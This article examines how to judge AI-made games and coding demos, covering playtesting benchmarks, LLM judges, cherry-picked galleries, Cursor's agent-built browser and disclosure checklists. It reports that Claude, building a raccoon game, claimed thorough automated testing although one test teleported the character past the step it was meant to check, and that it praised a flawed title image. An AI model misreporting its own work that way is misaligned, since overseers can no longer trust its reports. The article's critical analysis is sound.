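In Play2Code, one agent writes the game. A second plays it, with access to the screen and a short guide but not the code, then reports problems and suggests fixes. The first agent decides which suggestions to follow. They can repeat this for up to five rounds, and needed 3.2 on average. The playing agent never sees the requirements and doesn't award the final score, so its feedback can't reveal what the final scoring will check.

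Across three models, Play2Code met an average of 66.8% of the requirements, compared with 52.2% for an agent that built and ran its games without playing them and 29.7% for a single response. With GPT-5.4, each game cost about $17 using Play2Code, $12 using the agent that didn't play and $5 using a single response.

The 14.6-point gain over the agent that didn't play may not come entirely from playing, because the two systems differ in other ways, including their memory. But in a narrower test, when the researchers removed the player from Play2Code and had GPT-5.4 reread its own code instead, the score fell by a similar amount, from 72.3% to 58.7%.

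People were still better testers than the playing agent. On 50 of the games, the researchers used human volunteers instead, and the resulting games scored higher in every round. The difference was largest in the later rounds, when people kept finding subtle faults that the agent missed.

### Games that work but miss the brief

A game can play well and still not be what somebody asked for. *Movie2Game-Bench*, from November 2026, has agents turn 22 films into browser games. The agents choose the type of game. The judges assess the games' general quality and also check for 658 specific things from the films, such as plot turns, objects and action scenes.

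For plot, action and emotional development, each item gets a mark p for being present and a mark i for how far the player takes part in it. Both can be 0, ½ or 1, and the item scores

p × (0.1 + 0.9i).

A car chase that the player only reads about earns 0.1, even if the text is accurate. It earns 0.55 if the player chooses the driver's actions from a menu, and 1 if the player drives the car and the game responds suitably.

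GPT-6 Astra came first for general quality with 82.0 but scored 26.9 for its use of the films. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.0 for general quality and 36.0 for use of the films, the highest score on that measure. Across games, the two scores had a correlation of 0.11, so a game's general quality was almost no guide to how well it used its source.

All 14 models were worst at keeping the scenes that would have made good gameplay. Those scenes averaged 38 out of 100 for presence, compared with 55 for memorable places, objects and images. A screenshot could therefore look a lot like the film even if what the player did was unrelated to it.

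Failed games score zero here, but when an agent had produced several games for a film, the researchers used only the latest successful one. Although they didn't choose it for its quality, this rule makes a system look more dependable than its first attempts might have been.

Other software has the same problem, since code can work and still not be what a project wants. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind Devin, that measures whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI-written change into the code. Graders run tests that the agent hasn't seen and apply a rubric written by a maintainer, which covers things such as style and whether the change breaks something else (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result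 in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### How well the judges agree with people

Nearly all these scores depend on models judging other models' work. In several studies, people also assessed some of the same games. The table gives the rank correlations between the model judge's and people's assessments, which would be 1 if both put the games in exactly the same order.

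| Benchmark | What the judge scored | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| PlaytestArena | Requirements, checked by playing | 0.89 |
| *Spec2Game* | Rules and other specified behaviour | 0.78 |
| *Movie2Game-Bench* | The experience of play, from a questionnaire | 0.60 |
| *Spec2Game* | What the player sees | 0.56 |

The judges did better on definite requirements than on broader questions of quality. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because games are easier to rank when some are very good and others are very bad.

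PlaytestArena's judge agreed with a person on individual requirements almost as often as two people agreed with each other (87.9% versus 91.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66 for the judge and a person and 0.68 for two people.

The researchers also reviewed 50 of the judge's sessions and found that it had understood and played the game properly in 46, which suggests that most low scores reflected faults in the games. When it failed, it sometimes overlooked a small, faint button that people could see and concluded that the game wouldn't start. In a platform game that depended on timing, nobody could tell whether the jump was unfair or the judge was too slow. Shooters and action games scored lower than puzzles, perhaps partly because of the judge's slow reactions.

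Model players can also score games too highly. In *Movie2Game-Bench*, three of them gave an average of 48 points to games that people gave 37. They overrated content and presentation by 14 points but controls and the introduction to the game by only 4. Gemini's scores were 21 points too high on average and DeepSeek's only 1, but Gemini was better at telling good games from bad ones. Its ranking of the games had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, compared with 0.38 for DeepSeek's. All three players were also among the 14 models being tested, so any leniency towards their own games would have raised their results.

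Repeating the judgment doesn't reveal this sort of error. The judge in *GameCraft-Bench* gave almost identical scores when it was shown the same evidence ten times. But in a small comparison with people, its scores were 3.3 points higher than theirs overall and nearly 9 points higher on idle games, in which progress continues with little input from the player.

Changing the judge can change the verdict on individual games. Cai and colleagues had a Qwen judge and a GPT judge compare 27 pairs of games, each with one game by a Qwen model and one by a GPT model, and the judges disagreed about the winner in six. The Qwen judge chose the Qwen model's game 13 times and the GPT judge chose it 15 times, so the Qwen judge didn't favour games from its own model family. Averages over many games are more reliable than any single verdict, provided the judge's errors don't all go in the same direction.

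The result also depends on whether a judge rates a game alone or compares it with another. Bai and colleagues repainted a game's whole scene in one flat colour. A judge that rated one moment at a time mentioned the colour but gave the game the same level as before. The change was easy to spot when the game was shown side by side with another, so the team compares presentation in pairs.

### From an average to one clip

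These averages don't measure the chance of getting a good game. One model could meet half the requirements in every game, while another could meet all of them in half its games and none in the rest. Both would average 50%, but only the second would produce a perfect game to film for a demonstration.

A model with a low average score can therefore still produce a striking clip, but the clip won't be typical of its output. In *V-GameGym*, GPT-5 scored at least 80 on only 83 of the 2,219 games, or just under 4%, and below 40 on more than half. Someone who tried 50 of those tasks at random would still have had about an 85% chance of getting at least one game that scored 80 or higher.

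A benchmark ranking also may not apply to a clip made in a different harness. *Movie2Game-Bench* ran all 14 models in three harnesses on the same eight films. Grok 4.7 scored 21.5 in Claude Code and 43.9 in DeepSeek's harness. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 in DeepSeek's harness and lost to it in Codex.

Budgets differ even more. Astra spent an average of 16 minutes and $3.93 on each film in *Movie2Game-Bench*, whereas one of the summer's one-prompt 3D games reportedly cost $423. Most of the benchmarks also exclude human feedback, which can improve a game greatly. A detailed specification can give the model thousands of words of requirements to meet, while the hobbyist needs only a slope, a rider and some trees. Any of these differences can make a clip better than the model's benchmark average without anyone having cheated.

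A demonstration may use a newer model than the ones the benchmarks tested. Anthropic has released Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 since Opus 4.7, which led *GameCraft-Bench*. None of the game benchmarks here tested Fable 5.2, the company's "most capable model for technical work" according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A score of 41% from June is therefore poor evidence for doubting an impressive game made in December.

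The benchmarks are more useful for deciding what to check. Objects and menus usually worked better than rules, endings and responsive controls, so someone who opens the snowboarding game is better off checking whether the board turns promptly and whether the race can be won than looking at the trees.

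## Repeating the prompt and disclosing the work

Benchmarks show how a model performs on tasks that researchers chose. Learning how it usually performs on the task in a particular clip requires rerunning the clip's prompt. A fair rerun also uses the same model version, settings and harness. The tester decides in advance how many runs to make and what will count as a success, then keeps every output.

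Someone repeating a demonstration can easily get the settings wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 to developers in November 2025, reasoning was off by default. *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) recommends the "high" setting when intelligence and reliability matter more than speed. A developer who copied a prompt from a demonstration but kept the default may have tested a much weaker set-up than the one demonstrated.

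Fixing the number of runs in advance keeps testers from stopping as soon as they get the result they want, whether that is a good game or a bad one.

Running a prompt a few times is often enough to test a claim about a model. If a caption implies that a model makes a good snowboarding game at least half the time, five failures in five runs are strong evidence against it, because a model with a 50% success rate would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. But five runs of the $423 game from the summer would cost more than $2,000, so few people will check the most expensive demonstrations.

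If a person guided the model in the original demonstration, the rerun needs rules for that guidance too. *LLM Racing Games*, a hobbyist's comparison of models, gives each model the same prompts and then three corrective messages. The hobbyist plays the game and describes what goes wrong, such as reversed steering, without hinting at the cause. These rules limit how much a patient tester can help a favourite model.

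### OpenAI's space game

In August 2025 OpenAI published a gallery of websites, games and other programs, each made from a single prompt. The company described it in *GPT-5 Coding Examples* (2025) as a "curated collection" selected to show the model's strengths. A similar gallery accompanied GPT-5.1 in November and included a space game called *EV: Pocket Skirmish*. The prompt, about three sentences long, asked for a 2D game in which the player flies a ship, shoots asteroids and fights computer-controlled opponents, with creative ship designs and gameplay that worked and was fun. The game looked polished and played well, and its sound was bearable.

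A forum user who gave every new model a similar test tried to reproduce OpenAI's game. The user ran OpenAI's prompt several dozen times, across several models and settings, and got nothing comparable. GPT-5.1 reliably made a copy of the arcade game *Asteroids*, often with one or two glaring faults, very poor sound, and one or two enemy ships that barely worked. The user was certain that this wasn't a fluke and guessed that getting a game like OpenAI's would take a four-digit number of runs.

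OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December and replaced the gallery's examples with new outputs from the same prompts. The new space game was much simpler than the old one and similar to what the forum user had been getting.

Another user suggested that OpenAI's employees had competed to make games from single prompts and that the company had shown the best ones. Alternatively, OpenAI may have used more reasoning, a different harness or an unreleased version of the model, or someone may have sent further messages or edited the code. Nobody has established whether any of these happened.

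The replacement suggests that the first game was unusual, since a newer model would normally do at least as well. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI may have made fewer attempts the second time.

### What forty failures can prove

Suppose the forum user made 40 runs. As with pass@k, n independent runs with a success rate of p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

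(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is accurate for large n but too high for small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Forty failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 7%. At a true rate of 5%, the user would fail 40 times in a row about 13% of the time, while OpenAI would need only 20 tries on average to get its game, so ordinary cherry-picking could easily explain the episode. To show that the rate was below one in a thousand, the user would have needed about 3,000 failures.

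The evidence about GPT-5.1 is weaker still because the user split the runs among several models. If four models had ten runs each, the limit for any one of them would be 26%. The limit also applies only to the settings the user tried.

The four-digit estimate must instead rest on how much better OpenAI's game was than all the others. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 40 games will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and a one-in-a-thousand game about 3.1. So someone who finds OpenAI's game far better than the best of 40 others could reasonably guess that it was one in thousands.

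But quality may not follow a bell curve. Suppose the model usually copies *Asteroids* but produces a more ambitious design on 3% of runs. The ambitious games could be far better than the rest without being especially rare, and 40 runs would miss them all about 30% of the time. The user had good evidence that OpenAI's game was not typical of the set-ups tested, but not enough to conclude that the released model couldn't have made it.

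### Reading the record of the work

A record of how OpenAI made the game would have been more useful than another hundred reruns. A transcript is the most detailed kind of record, but it normally covers only one session. A maker who refined the prompt in an earlier session can therefore publish a transcript with a single human message.

Programmers also keep a commit history. A commit is a saved version of the code, labelled with a time and an author's name. The history can show whether thousands of lines appeared at once or somebody spent a weekend making small repairs. But the author's name is only a setting on the computer, so an agent's work may carry its owner's name. The owner can also combine or rewrite commits before publishing them.

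OpenAI published a build log, a written summary of the work, with *Paper Glider*, a game made with Codex and GPT-5.6 in which the player steers a paper aeroplane through rooms. The company printed the whole first prompt, which specifies details ranging from the lighting to the restart button, and listed the later stages. One stage added rugs, framed pictures and better shadows, but readers can't tell whether a person asked for these or the agent added them on its own. OpenAI also left out the number of runs, the cost and any known faults. Even so, a log like this would have answered some of the questions about *EV: Pocket Skirmish*.

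### Who built Cursor's browser?

People can disagree widely about a project even when its code is public, as they did over Cursor's agent-built browser. In January 2026, embedding-shapes couldn't build it from the published code. A week later Wilson Lin, the engineer behind it, showed it loading real pages. People also argued about how much of it the agents had written.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the post that started the dispute, described the goal as building a web browser "from scratch". Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went further on X. According to nindalf, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, Truell claimed that the browser had more than three million lines of code, with a from-scratch rendering engine (the part that turns a web page's code into a picture) and a custom JavaScript engine. But he also wrote that it "kind of works", according to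 Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

The forum user checked the project's list of outside libraries and found a ready-made JavaScript engine and parts of Servo, an existing browser engine. The user concluded that the browser was just calling code written by humans. The list did not justify that conclusion, because it shows which libraries a program can use but not how much of the work they do. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, answered that the agents were also developing page layout, painting, text handling and much else. In reply, a self-described browser expert accepted that the agents had done more than connect libraries, but called the result a "uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine.

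The library list also did not show how much Lin had supplied himself. He told the forum that the agents were developing the custom JavaScript engine in a copy of his personal parser project, so that part began with existing code.

The agents chose nearly all the outside libraries. Lin told Willison that one agent brought in the ready-made JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the agents writing the browser's own. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* attributed the use of such libraries to an oversight in the instructions, which was corrected in a later run by listing forbidden libraries.

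After the complaints, Lin published a version that built. Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a comment on Lin's post, describes following the new instructions on a Mac and getting a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, except for a huge plus sign near the search button. Willison thought such obvious glitches showed the browser wasn't just a wrapper around an existing rendering engine.

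Forum users then asked whether a person or an agent had repaired the build. One found a commit that seemed to involve Cursor's agent. The critic noticed that the commits were made under several names, with more than 3,700 under "root" and only two under "Ubuntu". Ubuntu is a common default name for someone who logs in to a rented Amazon server by hand, so a human may have made those two commits. But an agent started from such a login could commit under the same name.

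Lin claimed that nobody could steer the system during a run, so even a human repair wouldn't contradict him. In the longest run, the agents worked unattended for about a week, "with no human help", as Goldman's headline put it. However, Lin had started the project in November, and people had spent much longer than a week learning how to instruct the agents before that run. His team changed the instructions as the work went on, and he wrote that the harness and models mattered but "the prompts matter more".

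Cursor had kept a timestamped log of every agent message, action and command output. Readers could probably have identified the version in the video and the author of the repair from an extract covering the days around the announcement. The full log would have overwhelmed them, since the agents used tools about ten million times in a week; Lin's team used AI to search it.

Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) describes how the critic responded to the hype by building another browser. Over three days, one person steering one agent produced 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's project. The new browser used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. This is good evidence for what a skilled person can do with an agent, but it doesn't test Cursor's claim that a large group of agents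 can work unattended.

### Raccoon Heist

Willison's raccoon game is a better example for people who want to show what an AI can do. In 2022 he used GPT-3 to describe an imaginary game about a team of thieving raccoons, and an image generator to draw a screenshot of it. Four years later he gave both to Claude Fable 5 and asked it to build the game. *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (2026) prints the prompt and links to the transcript, the code and the playable game.

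The transcript shows work that players would never notice. Claude took screenshots of the game at phone size, found that the raccoon was invisible, and fixed it. It also found that an invisible part of the screen was blocking taps on the button for the next night.

It also shows why readers shouldn't rely on the model's own summary. Claude reported that it had checked everything with automated playthroughs. In its test of a guard dog, a code comment reads "walk near the dog", but the next line teleports the raccoon there, so the test didn't check whether a player can get there. Claude also called its title picture "gorgeous", although the game crops out the raccoon on a desktop computer.

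Willison played the game and wrote that "it's not a good game". The other two raccoons are only decoration, so there is no team. The game is very easy, and a player who has collected everything has nothing to do until dawn. He still found it very impressive as a starting point from one prompt. Someone who saw only his short video could easily have missed how dull the game becomes.

Two days later Willison gave the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and got a significantly better game. The player rescues two raccoons from a museum, then stacks the team up to steal a golden sardine. Willison added this result to the post, so readers could see that AI could use the same prompt to create the team missing from the first game. One run of each model is weak evidence about which is better, since one of two equally good models would still produce the better game.

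### What to put under a clip

The ways a demonstration can mislead suggest a few things to disclose. The ledger of effort covers some of them for a single run, and the rest concern the other runs and the finished program.

| What to disclose | What it helps readers judge | Raccoon Heist, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs and how the maker chose one | How often the prompt works | Not stated |
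| Human messages and edits | How much the model did alone | Prompt and transcript |
| Model, settings and harness | Whether a rerun is fair | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code for web |
| Supplied material | What the model had to start with | Two pictures and access to an image generator |
| Cost and time | Whether they could afford to repeat it | Not stated |
| Known faults | What the clip leaves out | No team, too easy, cropped title picture |
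| Playable version | Whether the program works | Link to game and code |

Even Willison's unusually open post has two gaps. The first may matter little, because the post reads as an account of a single session, but one more sentence would have removed the doubt.

Truell's caption for Cursor's browser was "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor". In a Hacker News discussion opened by embedding-shape, the critic's name there, a reader rewrote it to explain how the agents divided the work and to admit that the code didn't work yet. With the facts that came out later, a better caption might be:

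> AI agents wrote most of this experimental browser, using GPT-5.2 and other models. We revised the instructions during earlier runs, and the longest run then took about a week with no human messages. The agents used trillions of tokens, and their code uses several outside libraries and one engineer's existing JavaScript project. Pages load slowly, JavaScript is off, and many saved versions don't build. The version in the video is linked here.

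This is less exciting, but the achievement is still remarkable. Readers would also want to know the number of runs and the cost in dollars, which Lin's two posts don't include.

### What researchers already report

Researchers face a similar problem, because they often train a model many times with different settings and publish the best result. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed reporting the result to expect from each amount of computing, so that readers can see how much of a high score came from heavy computing.

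The same idea works for games. Suppose the hobbyist rates her six snowboarding games 0, 0, 30, 35, 40 and 85 out of 100. Someone who makes one attempt should expect the average, about 32. Half of the 20 possible sets of three games include the 85, and the best game in a set scores 61 on average. Reporting an expected score of 32 from one try, 61 from the best of three and 85 from the best of six is much more useful than showing a clip of the 85.

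Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, found that Dodge's way of estimating these figures is biased and tends to give results that are too low. The method in effect puts each result back before drawing the next, so it can count the same game several times. For the hobbyist's best of six it would give 69, although she made six games and the best scored 85. Tang and colleagues give an unbiased method, and the figures for the hobbyist avoid the bias by never counting a game twice.

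Conferences have turned such ideas into checklists. The Association for Computational Linguistics checklist, reprinted in *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), has entries for the source code, the average running time or energy use, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. It covers much of what a viewer needs to know about a demonstration, but has no entry for human messages during a run or for known faults.

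Checklists seem to help somewhat. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) compared papers from before and after a checklist was introduced and found that reporting had increased on 8 of 10 items, though it may then have stopped improving. Part of the increase may not be real, because the later figures came from researchers' answers about their own papers, while other people had checked the earlier papers by hand. Most reviewers at two conferences called the checklist at least somewhat useful. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that only 34% of those asked at an earlier conference thought the answers were useful for evaluating a paper.

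A conference can also refuse a paper that lacks this information, but anyone can post a clip without it. Companies could require the same information for their own galleries, and journalists could ask for it before writing about a demonstration.

### Burden, secrets and ignored caveats

A hobbyist can easily disclose the work in a short caption: "Best of 6 runs, 3 messages, rider and music supplied, left edge broken." Publishing a transcript takes more care, because it may contain private information or credentials, such as the key Willison gave Claude for the image generator. A maker who doesn't want to check the transcript can still give the number of messages and describe the important ones.

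Companies have a better reason to hold back some details, since a competitor could copy a good harness or prompt. This doesn't justify leaving out the number of runs or the known faults, which may be embarrassing but wouldn't show a competitor how to build anything. Lin's later post describes Cursor's harness at length, including several designs that failed, so companies can sometimes disclose more than they have to.

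The objection that readers ignore caveats is harder to answer. OpenAI called its GPT-5 gallery curated, yet the forum user who tried to reproduce the space game wrote a few months later that the company usually didn't cherry-pick. Perhaps the user took "curated" to mean that OpenAI had picked good prompts, not good runs. A label such as "best of 30 runs" would have been harder to misread. The caveat also has to appear in the clip itself, because people repost videos without the page that explained them.

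Most viewers will probably still skip the details, but a disclosure gives the others something specific to check. One programmer changed the discussion of Cursor's browser within days by trying to build it.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects to research checklists because someone who invented the results can tick "yes" on every item. A dishonest maker can fill in a disclosure list for a demonstration just as easily, but strangers can check some of it. They can open a playable link and, if they have the prompt and set-up, repeat the run, but they can't count the games that the maker deleted. The maker can make that number more believable by announcing the prompt and the number of runs before starting, then publishing every result, including the black screens.
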